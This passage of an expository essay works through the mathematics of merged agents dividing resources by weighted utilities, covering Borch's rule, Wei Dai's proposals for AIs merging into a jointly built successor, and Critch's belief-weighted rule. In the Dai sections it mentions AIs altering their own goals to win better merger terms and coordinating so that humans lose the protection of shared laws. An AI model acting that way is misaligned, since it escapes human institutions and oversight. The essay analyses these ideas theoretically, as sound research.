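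AI Prospects' *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how a vast increase in resources could reduce conflict, illustrates how strong the assumption of logarithmic utility is. Under that assumption, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. But the essay points out that most people would be far more eager to double their present income than to double a fortune they were about to receive anyway. It concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which people view it. A utility function that flattens faster than the logarithm would also fit this preference.

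Power utilities cover a range of such shapes. Let each value's marginal utility be x to the power −g, where g measures the curvature. Utility is linear at g = 0, has the shape of a square root at g = 0.5 and is logarithmic at g = 1, and above 1 it flattens faster still. The rule now gives

x/(R − x) = (w/W)^(1/g).

For a weight ratio of one millionth, the minor value's share comes out as follows:

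| Curvature g | Minor value's share of the budget |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10⁻¹² |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 6% |
| 10 | 20% |

The minor value's marginal utility has to be a million times the major value's to make up for its weight. At g = 2, marginal utility falls with the square of resources, so this happens when the minor value has a thousandth of the major value's resources. At g = 0.5, it happens only when the minor value has a trillionth. As g grows without limit, the division approaches an even split, whatever the weights.

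People's choices about their own income suggest that g is often well above 1. The economist Robert Barsky and colleagues estimated a median of around 7, with 5 percent of people at 1.3 or below and 5 percent at 33 or above. At g = 7, a weight ratio of one millionth would give a share of about 12 percent. But these estimates describe people's attitudes to their own money. The donor who buys vaccines could have linear utility in her vaccine budget even if she hated risking her salary.

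We can also use the formula in reverse, to work out a weight from a share. As *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* points out, infinitely many sets of weights are efficient, so choosing among them takes another condition. Bühlmann and Jewell added a fairness condition, that no company should profit at the others' expense over the long run, and found that exactly one efficient agreement satisfies it. Suppose two values merge on the similar condition that each keeps the share of resources it brought in, and the minor value brought a millionth. Then w/W is about 10⁻³ if g is 0.5, 10⁻⁶ if g is 1 and 10⁻¹² if g is 2. A minor value given a weight of 10⁻¹² this way loses nothing by merging.

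Exponential utility gives a different pattern. Let each value's utility be 1 − e^(−x/c), which starts at 0 and approaches 1 without reaching it. The constant c sets how many units it takes to get most of the way, since 3c units bring a value to 0.95. The rule gives

x = R/2 − (c/2) × ln(W/w),

as long as this is above zero. Compared with an even split, a low weight costs the minor value a fixed number of units, however large the budget is. For a weight ratio of one millionth the cost is about 6.9 × c. If c is 5, the minor value gets nothing from a budget of 60, about 15 units from a budget of 100, and 465 units from a budget of 1,000. By then the major value has nearly everything it could want, and even a millionth of the minor value's utility counts for more than the little that remains to be gained on the major side.

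### A minor value that needs only a little

Suppose now that the major value is linear and the minor value is satiable. The minor value's utility rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the first s units and then stops. The major value's utility also runs from 0 to 1, over the whole budget. Each unit that goes to the major value adds W/R to the weighted sum, while each of the minor value's first s units adds w/s. The minor value therefore gets all s units if

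w/W > s/R

and nothing if w/W is smaller than s/R. For a minor value that needs 5 units out of 100, the threshold is 5 percent. A weight ratio of 0.06 brings it all 5 units, and a ratio of 0.04 brings it none. In the earlier case of a 100-million-unit budget, a weight of one millionth is 20 times the threshold. A tiny weight is enough for a value whose needs are a still tinier fraction of the budget.

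The minor value's utility has a kink at s units. The unit before it adds 1/s and the unit after it adds nothing, so Borch's rule has no single marginal utility to use. Lemaire's *Exchange de risques entre assureurs et theorie des jeux* extended Borch's theorem to utilities of this kind. Here the merged agent stops at s because the last unit it gave the minor value was worth more there than it would have been to the major value, and the next would be worth less.

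The threshold changes if the major value is not linear. If its utility is the square root of its fraction of the budget, its last unit adds only half as much as under linear utility, so the threshold is about half of s/R when s is small. If its utility is the square of that fraction, the threshold is about twice s/R. If S units fully satisfy the major value, further units add nothing to it, so the other R − S units can go to the minor value at any positive weight. At a weight of zero, the merged agent would not care whether anyone used those units.

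It may seem that the minor value gets all or nothing only because its utility is a straight line with a kink, and that a smoothly concave utility would always secure it at least a little. It does not. Let the major value stay linear and let the minor value's utility be ln(1 + x/s), which is concave everywhere and never stops rising. Its marginal utility is 1/(s + x), so the rule gives

x = (w/W) × R − s.

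With a budget of R = 100 and s = 5, the minor value gets 5 units at a weight ratio w/W of 0.1 and 1 unit at 0.06. At 0.04 the formula gives −1, so the minor value gets nothing. The slope of its utility at zero is 1/s, as for the satiable value, so the threshold ratio is again s/R, which is 0.05 here. If the minor value's utility were ln x, which has an infinite slope at zero, it would get (w/W) × R units, or 4 units at a ratio of 0.04.

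A concave minor value is therefore sure of a share only if its slope at zero is infinite, or at least steep enough for its weight and the budget. With s = 1,000 and a weight ratio of one millionth, a minor value with utility ln(1 + x/s) gets nothing until the budget passes a billion units. These weights multiply the unscaled ln(1 + x/s). The 0-to-1 rule would require rescaling it to reach 1 at the whole budget. In the example with 100 units, that would make its slope at zero about a third as steep and raise the threshold from 5 to 15 percent.

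### Values with different curvature

When one value is more curved than the other, the shares change with the size of the budget even though the weights stay fixed. The lecture notes *Aggregation, risk sharing, and pareto optimality* work out a case in which two people have equal weights but one person's value is twice as curved as the other's. The person with the more curved value receives c₁ out of a total c, where c₁² + c₁ = c. Her share is larger in bad times than in good ones. She gets 73 percent when the total is 0.5, half when it is 2, 9.5 percent when it is 100, and about a millionth when it is a trillion.

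Borch found a general formula for how a merged agent divides each additional unit of a growing budget. The agent divides it in proportion to the members' risk tolerances, and its own risk tolerance is the sum of theirs. Risk tolerance is marginal utility divided by the rate at which marginal utility is falling, so for a power utility with curvature g, it is x/g at x units. The formula holds because the two members' weighted marginal utilities are equal before the unit arrives and must be equal afterward, so both have to fall by the same percentage. The weights cancel out of that calculation and affect the division of the next unit only through the amounts the members already have.

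If both values have the same g, their tolerances are proportional to what they already hold, so their shares stay constant as the budget grows. If the minor value is less curved, it receives more than its current share of each new unit. For example, with a weight ratio of one millionth, a logarithmic major value and a minor value with g = 0.5, the minor value receives about a millionth of a budget of a million units, 0.1 percent of a billion, 38 percent of a trillion and 97 percent of a quadrillion.

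Linear utility is the extreme case because its marginal utility never falls and its risk tolerance is infinite. Borch observed that a risk-neutral participant should therefore carry all the risk. As a budget grows, once a linear value receives anything, it receives every further unit.

Suppose the major value has logarithmic utility and W = 1, and the minor value is linear, with each unit it receives adding 10⁻⁹ to the weighted sum. The budget is 10¹² units. When the major value has y units, one more adds 1/y, which falls to 10⁻⁹ when y reaches a billion. The first billion units therefore go to the major value and the rest go to the minor value, which ends up with 99.9 percent of the budget. With a budget of 500 million units, the minor value would have received nothing. Compared with giving the major value the whole trillion, this division lowers the major value's utility by about 6.9 and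 adds 999 to the weighted sum through the minor value.

Whether 10⁻⁹ per unit is a small weight depends on the scale. Over the whole budget it adds up to 1,000. The major value's utility has no lower bound, but if we replace it with ln(1 + y), which starts at 0, it reaches only about 27.6 over the same budget. If we then rescale both utilities to run from 0 to 1, the minor value has about 36 times the major value's weight. With one millionth of the major value's weight on that scale, the minor value would receive nothing. It would receive resources only once its weight passed about 3.6 percent of the major value's, and at 10 percent it would receive 64 percent of the budget.

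### The one-resource cases compared

In the table, r is the weight ratio w/W, and y is the number of units the major value receives. The last column uses r = 10⁻⁶ and a budget of 10¹² units, with s and c equal to 1,000 where they appear.

| Major value | Minor value | Scale of the weights | What the minor value receives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | Same utility per unit | Nothing if r < 1, everything if r > 1, any amount if r = 1 | Nothing |
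| ln y | ln x | Same utility per doubling | A share of r/(1 + r) | A millionth |
| Power, curvature g | Power, curvature g | Same marginal utility at one unit | r^(1/g) times what the major value receives | 10⁻¹² at g = 0.5, 0.1% at g = 2, 6% at g = 5 |
| 1 − e^(−y/c) | 1 − e^(−x/c) | 0 to 1 | R/2 − (c/2) × ln(1/r), or nothing if this is negative | Just under half |
| Linear | Linear up to s, then flat | 0 to 1 | All of s if r > s/R, nothing if r < s/R | All 1,000 units |
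| Linear | ln(1 + x/s) | Major value 0 to 1, minor value as written | rR − s if r > s/R, otherwise nothing | 999,000 units |
| Linear | ln x | Major value 0 to 1, minor value as written | rR | 1 million units |
| Satisfied by S units | Always gains from more | Any | At least R − S | Whatever the major value cannot use |
| Power, curvature b | Power, curvature a | Same marginal utility at one unit | The x for which x^a = r × (R − x)^b | 38% if a = 0.5 and b = 1, a billionth if a = 2 and b = 1 |
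| ln y | Linear | Minor value gains 1 per unit | R − 1/r if R > 1/r, otherwise nothing | All but a million units (99.9% of the budget if r = 10⁻⁹) |

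## Merging machines with linear or all-or-nothing goals

When two agents have values that are linear in the same resource, maximizing a weighted sum of those values gives the whole resource to the agent with the larger weight. Insurers rarely face this problem because they dislike risk. But a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible would have linear utility, and people who discussed how such machines might cooperate soon encountered the same problem.

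### A jointly built successor

In *trade or merge*, a message to the SL4 mailing list on advanced AI, Wei Dai (2008) started with two corporations that want to cooperate. They can trade, but then they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses owners suffer when managers pursue their own interests.

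Two AIs have the same choice, but Dai thought merging would suit them better. They could build a third AI that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions, and give it all their information and assets. They would have to check the new AI only once, while building it, and would have no managers to watch afterward. Harsanyi's theorem, which Dai did not cite, explains why a weighted average is the natural choice. Dai suggested that any society of AIs might keep merging until only one agent was left.

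The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates this message to July 16, 2008, two days after Dai wrote to the same list about how an AI could prove what source code it runs. Tim Freeman proposed a method for that. To prove to B that it runs a certain program, A lets B watch the construction of a new machine that runs the program. A then shuts down and gives the new machine all its resources. In a LessWrong post of July 31, 2009, Dai pointed out that two AIs could merge by the same method if B also shuts down and hands over its resources. He called this secure joint construction.

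The AIs can avoid the risk of a handover by programming the new machine to carry out the joint plan only if both hand over their resources. If only one does, the machine acts exactly as that AI would.

Suppose each AI gives such a machine a joint plan and a fallback. If the plans match, the machine carries out the plan. Otherwise, it plays the two fallbacks. An AI's security level is the best expected result it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. The machine can enforce any plan, including one with random draws, that gives both AIs at least their security levels, because each can choose a fallback that holds the other to that level if the other refuses the plan.

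Merging replaces courts, but the AIs still have to bargain over a plan. It also assumes that each AI has a utility function that others can read and combine, but a large neural network may not contain an explicit one. An AI might also change its own goals before the merger to get better terms, for example by making itself furious at getting a small share.

*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later post, argues that AIs that can overcome these obstacles and merge their utility functions would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves. Humans then couldn't rely on sharing the protection of those laws.

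### Paperclips and staples

Dai soon found a case in which the merger fails. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, a message of September 7, Dai (2008) imagined one AI that gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. A second AI has the same goal for staples. At most one can succeed, and both would fail if a war devastated them or if each peacefully converted half of the universe. So both could gain from cooperating, but not by dividing the universe evenly.

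Suppose they build a successor that adds the two utilities with equal weights. It has a 90 percent chance of success if it pursues paperclips and an 89 percent chance if it pursues staples, so it makes paperclips. It would do the same if the gap were a thousandth of a percentage point. The staple AI has given up its resources and has no chance of success, except perhaps if paperclips become impossible along the way and the successor turns to staples.

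No choice of weights makes the successor give each goal a fair chance. If paperclips have a weight of 1 and staples a weight of w, the successor compares 0.90 with 0.89 × w. It uses the whole universe for paperclips if w is below about 1.011 and for staples if w is above that.

If the AIs know these probabilities before they merge, the one whose goal would lose refuses. Dai wrote that this AI should agree only if the merger gives it close to a 50 percent chance of success. The minimum chance an AI should accept depends on what would happen without a merger. If a war would give each AI a 40 percent chance of winning, with a 20 percent chance that both lose, either AI should accept anything above 40 percent. A weaker AI with only a 30 percent chance of winning should accept anything above 30 percent. Dai's figure fits two equally strong AIs that face little risk of both losing.

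Both AIs might accept a lottery between the two plans, but an expected-utility successor cannot strictly prefer it to both plans. A fair coin toss between paperclips and staples scores 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.89 = 0.895, which is less than the 0.90 for the paperclip plan alone. The independence axiom rules out such a preference for any choice of weights. Diamond's example of one kidney and two patients raises the same difficulty, except that here either AI can refuse to merge.

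Dai concluded that two rational AIs may refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into an "irrational" one, so we shouldn't expect AIs to obey standard decision theory. He thought the theory was created for individuals, whereas AIs may have to represent the beliefs and interests of groups. By his 2009 post, he had turned to cooperative game theory, which studies agents that can make binding agreements, because only its solutions give every AI enough reason to merge.

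### Tossing the coin before building the successor

Later discussions on LessWrong took up a simpler solution, in which the two AIs hand their resources to a device they both trust. The device tosses a coin and builds an AI that maximizes the winner's utility function. This successor is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, with a weight of 1 on one goal and 0 on the other. It never has to prefer a lottery to both of its outcomes, because the device tosses the coin before building the successor.

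With a fair coin, the paperclip AI has a 45 percent chance of success and the staple AI has 44.5 percent, both better than the 40 percent each would get from a war. A biased coin can also work. If staples win the draw with probability s, the staple AI prefers the merger to war when 0.89 × s is above 0.4, and the paperclip AI does when 0.90 × (1 − s) is above 0.4. Any s from about 45 to 55.5 percent meets both conditions, and the AIs can bargain over where in that range to settle.

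The AIs have to give up their resources before the draw, because a loser that still controlled its share would be tempted to renege. The device that holds the resources in the meantime has to be a mechanism with fixed instructions. If it were already an agent with equal weights on the two goals, it would skip the draw and make paperclips.

Two AIs could use a coin they both trust to give a minor value a one-in-a-million chance. Each chooses a number from 0 to 999,999, and the device adds the two and keeps the last six digits. The minor value wins if all six are zero. As long as one of the AIs chooses at random, every result is equally likely, whatever the other does. Both must commit to their numbers before either sees the other's, since an AI that saw the other's number first could fix the result.

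The toss resolves Dai's practical worry, because both AIs can now agree to merge and the successor is coherent, but it doesn't fully resolve the theoretical one. Before the draw, the pair chooses a lottery rather than either of its possible outcomes, a choice no single expected-utility agent would strictly prefer. Harsanyi's theorem therefore applies to the successor but not to the pair. This seems a minor problem, since two separate AIs don't have to behave like one agent before they merge.

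### Dividing a dollar

The same problem occurs when the goals are linear instead of all-or-nothing. Suppose two agents with linear utility have a dollar to divide, and get nothing if they can't agree. Unequal weights give the whole dollar to the agent with the larger weight. An even split is therefore optimal only under equal weights, which make every other split optimal too.

An agent with equal weights therefore has no reason to keep to the split that its members agreed on. If passing money to the minor value costs even a hundredth of a cent per dollar, the major value gets the whole dollar. John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, picks the even split here. If one side gets x and the other 1 − x, the product x × (1 − x) is largest at one half. Equal weights are consistent with that split, but they don't favor it over any other.

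One proposal on LessWrong was for the agents to bargain over a probability distribution of weights instead of the weights themselves, then draw once from it to set the successor's weights. The minor value gets the dollar if the draw puts w above W. If W is 1 and w is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the minor value has a 50 percent chance of getting the dollar. If the agents have agreed that the minor value's expected share should be 30 cents, they choose a distribution in which w has a 30 percent chance of exceeding W. Any division of the dollar can be reached this way in expectation.

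Drawing the weights at random is wasteful where the frontier is curved. For example, if two values with square-root utility share a budget of 100, fixed equal weights give each value 50 units and a utility of 7.07. If a coin toss instead gives one value a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.5, the first gets 80 units and the second gets 20, for utilities of 8.94 and 4.47. Each value's expected utility before the toss is then only 6.71. The agents should randomize over weights only where the frontier is flat and use fixed weights where it is curved.

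Sometimes uncertainty about the world can replace the coin flip. Suppose two agents with linear goals merge with equal weights before they know which of them will get more utility from each unit of resource. Each has an even chance of being the one that gets 1.1 units of utility per unit of resource, while the other gets 1. The merged agent maximizes the fixed weighted sum by giving all 100 units to whichever goal yields more, so each agent expects 0.5 × 110 = 55 units of utility, against 52.5 from an even split. But if one agent's goal has a millionth of the other's weight, this helps that agent only if there is some chance that a unit of resource will produce over a million times as much utility for its goal as for the other.

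### Breaking ties in a fixed order

A merged agent can also have a rule for ties, such as "maximize the sum of the two utilities, and if options tie, choose the one best for the minor value." In the dollar example, this rule gives the minor value everything. It is more useful where a flat stretch of the frontier turns smoothly into a curved one.

Suppose the budget is 100 units and the major value is linear, gaining 1 from each unit. The minor value also gains 1 from each of its first 50 units, but its gain per unit then falls steadily to 0.5 at the hundredth. With equal weights, every division that gives the minor value between 0 and 50 units has the same weighted sum. At a weight ratio w/W of 0.99 the minor value gets nothing, and at 1.01 it gets about 51 units. No ratio makes 50 units the only best choice, and no lottery between other divisions gives both values exactly the same expected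 payoffs as that division. If the weights are equal and ties are broken in the minor value's favor, the merged agent gives it exactly 50 units.

In practice this hardly matters, because a ratio of 1.0001 gives the minor value 50.01 units. With finitely many outcomes, the tie-breaking rule is unnecessary, since any point on a flat stretch is a mixture of the stretch's corners. An agent with such a rule also violates continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. If A beats B only on the tie-break, and C has a lower sum than both, then a mixture of A with any chance of C, however small, is worse than B.

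Tie-breaking matters more to a minor value whose weight is zero. The merged agent then maximizes only the major value, and if that value is satiable, the agent is indifferent to how the leftover resources are used. A tie-breaking rule that favors the minor value requires the agent to use all of those resources for it.

### A millionth for certain or a one-in-a-million chance

Suppose two agents with linear goals are considering a merger, and the smaller one holds a millionth of their combined resources. Both use resources equally well. The smaller agent can keep its millionth by not merging, or by signing a treaty that reserves it. If they instead merge into a single agent that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their goals, the smaller agent's goal can get a millionth for certain only if both goals, once weighted, yield exactly the same return per unit of resources. With even a slight difference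 in returns, all the resources go to one goal. A lottery avoids this problem. The successor maximizes the smaller agent's goal with a probability of one in a million, and the larger agent's goal otherwise. The smaller agent's goal then gets a millionth of the resources in expectation, and the successor never has to balance the two goals.

Whether this is a good deal for the minor value depends on the shape of its utility function. The table compares the two arrangements, with each utility scaled from 0 for no resources to 1 for the whole budget.

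| Minor value's utility | A millionth of the budget for certain | A one-in-a-million chance of the whole budget |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Square root of its share | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Linear up to 5 units out of 100 million, then flat | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 1 if it gets at least 60 percent, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.000001 |

A linear minor value doesn't mind which it gets, and neither does a linear major value.

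A minor value with square-root utility is a thousand times better off with the certain share than with the lottery. If the major value also has square-root utility, it is better off too, since giving up a millionth of the budget lowers its utility by about 0.0000005, half as much as the lottery does. Both are better off with any certain share between a trillionth and about two millionths of the budget than with the lottery. A fixed weight of one millionth gives the minor value about a trillionth of the budget, which is worth about as much to it as the lottery and lowers the major value's utility by about two million times less than the lottery does.

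The satiable minor value needs 5 units, so its certain share of a millionth of the budget, which is 100 units, satisfies it completely without a draw. Against a linear major value, a fixed weight of one millionth is 20 times the threshold for receiving all 5 units. If the weight were a hundred-millionth, a fifth of the threshold, the fixed sum would give it nothing. If it had brought one unit to the merger, it could ask for a 20 percent chance of 5 units, which has the same expected utility as keeping the one unit and takes the same one unit on average from the major value. A satiable value gains much more from a chance of receiving only what it can use than from a chance of receiving the whole budget that takes the same average amount from the major value.

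Only an agent with the all-or-nothing value in the last row strictly prefers the lottery. The staple AI gains nothing from a millionth of the universe, or even from 59 percent of it. The only thing a weak partner with such a goal can gain from a merger is a small chance of getting more than 60 percent.

### Efficiency before and after the toss

Whether a coin toss is efficient depends on when we judge it. Economists call an arrangement ex ante efficient if, before the toss, no alternative would raise one member's expected utility without lowering another's. They call an outcome ex post efficient if, after the toss, no change would benefit one member without hurting another.

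Ex ante efficiency is the stronger requirement. If one of a lottery's possible outcomes allowed a Pareto improvement, the members could agree in advance to make that improvement whenever the outcome came up, which would raise someone's expected utility without lowering anyone else's. So an ex ante efficient lottery has only ex post efficient outcomes. The converse is false. Suppose a coin toss gives all 100 units to one of the two values with square-root utility. Either outcome is ex post efficient, because any transfer to the loser would lower the winner's utility. But an even split would give both values higher expected utility than the coin toss does.

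When two agents with linear values divide a dollar, the toss passes both tests. Before the toss, no other division would raise one agent's expected amount without lowering the other's. Afterward, the loser would like to toss again but the winner would not, so they have no joint reason to reopen the deal.

A toss can fail both tests if the successor pursues only the winner's goal. If the satiable minor value wins the draw for the whole budget of 100 million units, the successor uses 5 units and has no reason to do anything with the other 99,999,995. Breaking ties in the loser's favor fixes this. The successor maximizes the winner's utility first, and then the loser's among the options that are equally good for the winner. The major value then loses only 5 units when it loses the draw. In Dai's example, the same rule would give the loser up to 40 percent of the universe, which is worthless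 to it, but a third, linear value could use that 40 percent if it had joined the merger.

The same rule does little for a minor value that loses to a linear major value, because additional resources always increase a linear value, so the successor has none to spare. A minor value with a one-in-a-million chance of winning will almost certainly lose, and the successor then has no more reason to help it than if the two machines had never merged.

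## Different beliefs and weights that change with evidence

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that all members agree on the probabilities in each lottery. The paperclip and staple AIs agreed on each plan's chance of success, but parties to a merger often disagree about facts as well as goals. When they do, a merged agent with one set of beliefs and fixed weights can pass up deals that all its members want. To avoid this, it has to change the weights as evidence comes in, so a value that starts with a weight of one millionth may end up with a much larger or smaller one.

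### Agreeing for opposite reasons

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two men who may fight a duel. Each has a utility of 1 for winning, 0 for not fighting and −5 for losing. If each is 85 percent sure that he will win, each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from the duel, so both prefer to fight. An agent that respects their unanimous preferences has to let them. But if they fight, their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins, so an agent that gives them equal weights and has a single set of beliefs prefers that they not fight, whatever those beliefs are.

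Economists call this spurious unanimity. The gentlemen agree on what to do only because their opposite goals and contradictory beliefs cancel out.

Several impossibility results grew out of this problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied groups that form their beliefs only from members' beliefs and their values only from members' values. If such a group respects unanimous beliefs and always makes Pareto-optimal decisions, it has to adopt a single member's beliefs.

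Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, a working paper whose journal version appeared in 1995, didn't assume that beliefs and values are combined separately. He assumed that the members and the merged agent all satisfy the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, under which an agent's choices reveal both its utilities and its probabilities. The results depend on which Pareto condition we add:

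- Suppose the merged agent only has to be indifferent whenever all members are. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs, up to a constant, and its probabilities must be a weighted sum of their probabilities. If the members' probabilities or utilities are affinely independent, meaning that no member's can be built from the others' by weighting and adding a constant, these requirements lead to some form of dictatorship by one member.
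- Suppose we add the strong Pareto condition, and there is some minimal agreement among the members. If their probabilities are affinely independent, no merged agent can satisfy everything unless the members have identical utilities. If their utilities are affinely independent, the members must have identical probabilities.

Two members' probabilities are affinely independent whenever they differ, so even a slight disagreement about facts causes the problem. With more members, there are exceptions when some members' beliefs or utilities are mixtures of others'. The problem remains even if members can leave some options unranked. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) derives a severe impossibility result for such incomplete preferences from a counterpart of the Pareto principle, and again traces it to spurious unanimity.

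Gilboa and colleagues respond by weakening the Pareto condition, so that the merged agent must follow unanimous indifference only between options whose outcome probabilities all members agree on. This condition holds exactly when the merged agent's utility is a linear combination of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a linear combination of theirs. The merged agent is then an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, and it can forbid the duel.

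That seems right for an observer judging on behalf of a society, but less attractive to agents deciding whether to merge. Each of them judges the merger by its own beliefs and has no reason to accept a merged agent that turns down a bet both sides want. It makes more sense for them to keep the full Pareto condition and give up the single set of beliefs.

### Critch's rule

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the mathematician Andrew Critch works out what a merged agent has to do in that case. He considers two players who build a machine to act for them over a fixed number of steps. At each step the machine receives an observation and takes an action, and it remembers everything. The players know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A policy specifies what the machine does after every possible history, and it is Pareto-optimal if no other policy looks better to both players,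 each judging by their own beliefs.

Let P stand for the major value's probabilities and Q for the minor value's. Critch proved that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are starting weights W and w, neither of them negative and adding up to 1, such that after every history the machine chooses the action α that maximizes

W × P(o | a) × E_P[U | h, α] + w × Q(o | a) × E_Q[u | h, α].

The symbols have these meanings:

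- h is the history so far, made up of the observations o and the machine's past actions a.
- P(o | a) is the probability that the major value's beliefs gave in advance to the observations o, supposing the machine took the actions a. Q(o | a) is the same for the minor value.
- E_P[U | h, α] is the major value's expected utility if the machine takes action α now and follows the policy afterward. It uses the major value's own beliefs, updated on the history. E_Q[u | h, α] is the same for the minor value.

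The worth of an action depends on what the machine will do later, so we work backward from the last step, which is why Critch calls the rule a recursion. Unlike Harsanyi's formula, the rule uses each value's own beliefs to estimate its prospects, and multiplies each weight by the probability that those beliefs gave to what the machine has seen. After observations o, the ratio of the minor value's weight to the major value's is therefore w/W times Q(o | a)/P(o | a).

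The proof has three steps.

1. The machine can choose at random between policies before it starts. Any mixture of two attainable pairs of expected utilities is therefore attainable, and the frontier has no dents. Every point on such a frontier maximizes W × E_P[U] + w × E_Q[u] for some weights.
2. Now imagine a single decision problem that starts with a hidden coin toss. With probability W, the world works as the major value believes and the machine earns U. With probability w, the world works as the minor value believes and the machine earns u. The machine's expected utility in this problem is exactly the sum in step 1, so a policy is Pareto-optimal for the two values if and only if it is optimal here.
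3. In a single decision problem, an optimal policy does the best it can after each history, given what it has learned. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the coin chose the major value's world is proportional to W × P(o | a), and the probability that it chose the minor value's is proportional to w × Q(o | a). Multiplying each value's expected utility by these numbers gives the rule.

The coin is only a device for the proof. Critch speculates that a person who followed this rule for several moral outlooks, each with its own beliefs about the world, would come to favor some of them as evidence accumulated. To that person, the shift might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

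### The rule as a bet

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the rule with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each has a utility of 30 for the whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement before they see the cake. No fixed weights produce it. If Alice's weight is between a third and two thirds of the total, the robot always splits the cake. If it is above two thirds, Alice gets the whole cake whatever its color, and if it is below one third, Bob does. At exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie, but however the robot breaks the tie, one person expects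 at most 20.

Under Critch's rule, Alice and Bob can start with equal weights. When the robot sees a red cake, it multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Alice now has 90 percent of the total weight, which is above two thirds, so she gets the cake. If they had been only 60 percent sure of their colors, her weight would have risen only to 60 percent and the robot would have split the cake. They would also prefer the split in that case, since the bet would be worth only 18 to each.

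The rule makes every bet of this kind that both sides would accept at the start. It also helps to explain why Mongin later found a way around the impossibility. *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* allows the utility of an outcome to depend on the state of the world, as the value of money might depend on whether its owner is alive. If this dependence has no limits, the impossibility disappears, but choices no longer reveal the agent's probabilities. When Mongin added enough structure to recover them, more limited impossibility results returned. Critch's machine has the same ambiguity. Without changing any of its choices, we could describe it as having only the major value's beliefs, plus a utility function that counts the minor value's utility Q/P times as heavily in worlds where it sees those observations.

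### Twenty observations

Suppose a minor value starts with one millionth of the major value's weight, and the merged agent watches a light that flashes red or green once a day. The minor value's beliefs give every flash probability 1 of being green, while the major value's beliefs treat each flash as a fair coin toss. Each green flash is twice as probable under the minor value's beliefs, so it doubles the minor value's weight relative to the major value's. After 20 green flashes, that relative weight has grown by a factor of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and the two weights are about equal.

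The table shows how the merged agent would divide a budget it spends after a given number of green flashes. Under the linear values, each unit of resource adds one unit of utility.

| Green flashes | Weight ratio w/W | Minor value's share, both linear | Minor value's share, both logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | Nothing | A millionth |
| 10 | 0.001 | Nothing | 0.1% |
| 19 | 0.52 | Nothing | 34% |
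| 20 | 1.05 | Everything | 51% |
| 30 | 1,074 | Everything | 99.9% |

With linear utilities, the arrangement amounts to a single large bet. If the merged agent spends 100 units after the twentieth flash, all of them go to the minor value if every flash was green and to the major value otherwise. Under the major value's beliefs, the chance of losing is 1 in 1,048,576, so its expected loss is about 0.0001 units. Under the minor value's beliefs, it is certain to receive all 100. If the minor value had contributed a millionth of the resources to the merger, it could have bought this bet at the major value's odds.

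The minor value's certainty is risky because it assigned zero probability to a red flash. The first red flash therefore reduces its weight to zero permanently, and it then gets nothing even with logarithmic utility. If it had instead assigned red a 1 percent chance each day, a red flash would have divided its weight ratio by 50, and six more green flashes would have made up the loss.

If the major value instead assigns probability 1 to every flash being green, and the minor value assigns each flash an independent 50 percent chance of being green, each green flash halves the minor value's weight relative to the major value's. If the two start with equal weights, a linear minor value gets nothing after a single green flash. A logarithmic one gets a third of the budget after one flash, 0.1 percent after ten and about a millionth after 20. A minor value that started with a millionth of the weight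 would be down to about a trillionth after 20. But a single red flash would then give it everything, because the major value assigned red zero probability.

A satiable minor value can still receive its full amount after a few bad predictions. In the earlier case of 5 units out of 100 million, a weight of one millionth was 20 times the threshold. The minor value therefore still receives all 5 units after its weight has been halved four times, and receives none after the fifth halving.

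These changes affect only the budget the merged agent has not yet spent. If the agent spent most of it in the first week, the minor value would gain little from its better forecasts.

### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule in a small simulation where an agent moves around a grid representing a frozen lake with two goals. The agent's first owner wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. Its second owner wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice makes each move fail with probability 0.2. A planning algorithm computed the agent's policy in advance.

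When the researchers ran the agent in a world without slipping, it first headed toward goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the first owner's relative weight by 1/0.8, or 1.25. After eight successful moves in a row, that weight had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned toward goal 1. In the slippery world, the agent's first move failed. The first owner had ruled this out, so that owner's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

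Desai and colleagues also estimated the reward each losing owner would expect at every point on the path, by simulating the agent 100 times from that point in the world the owner believed in. The second owner's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned away from goal 2, then dropped sharply. The first owner would have stopped expecting a reward after the first slip. Desai and colleagues note that an owner in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

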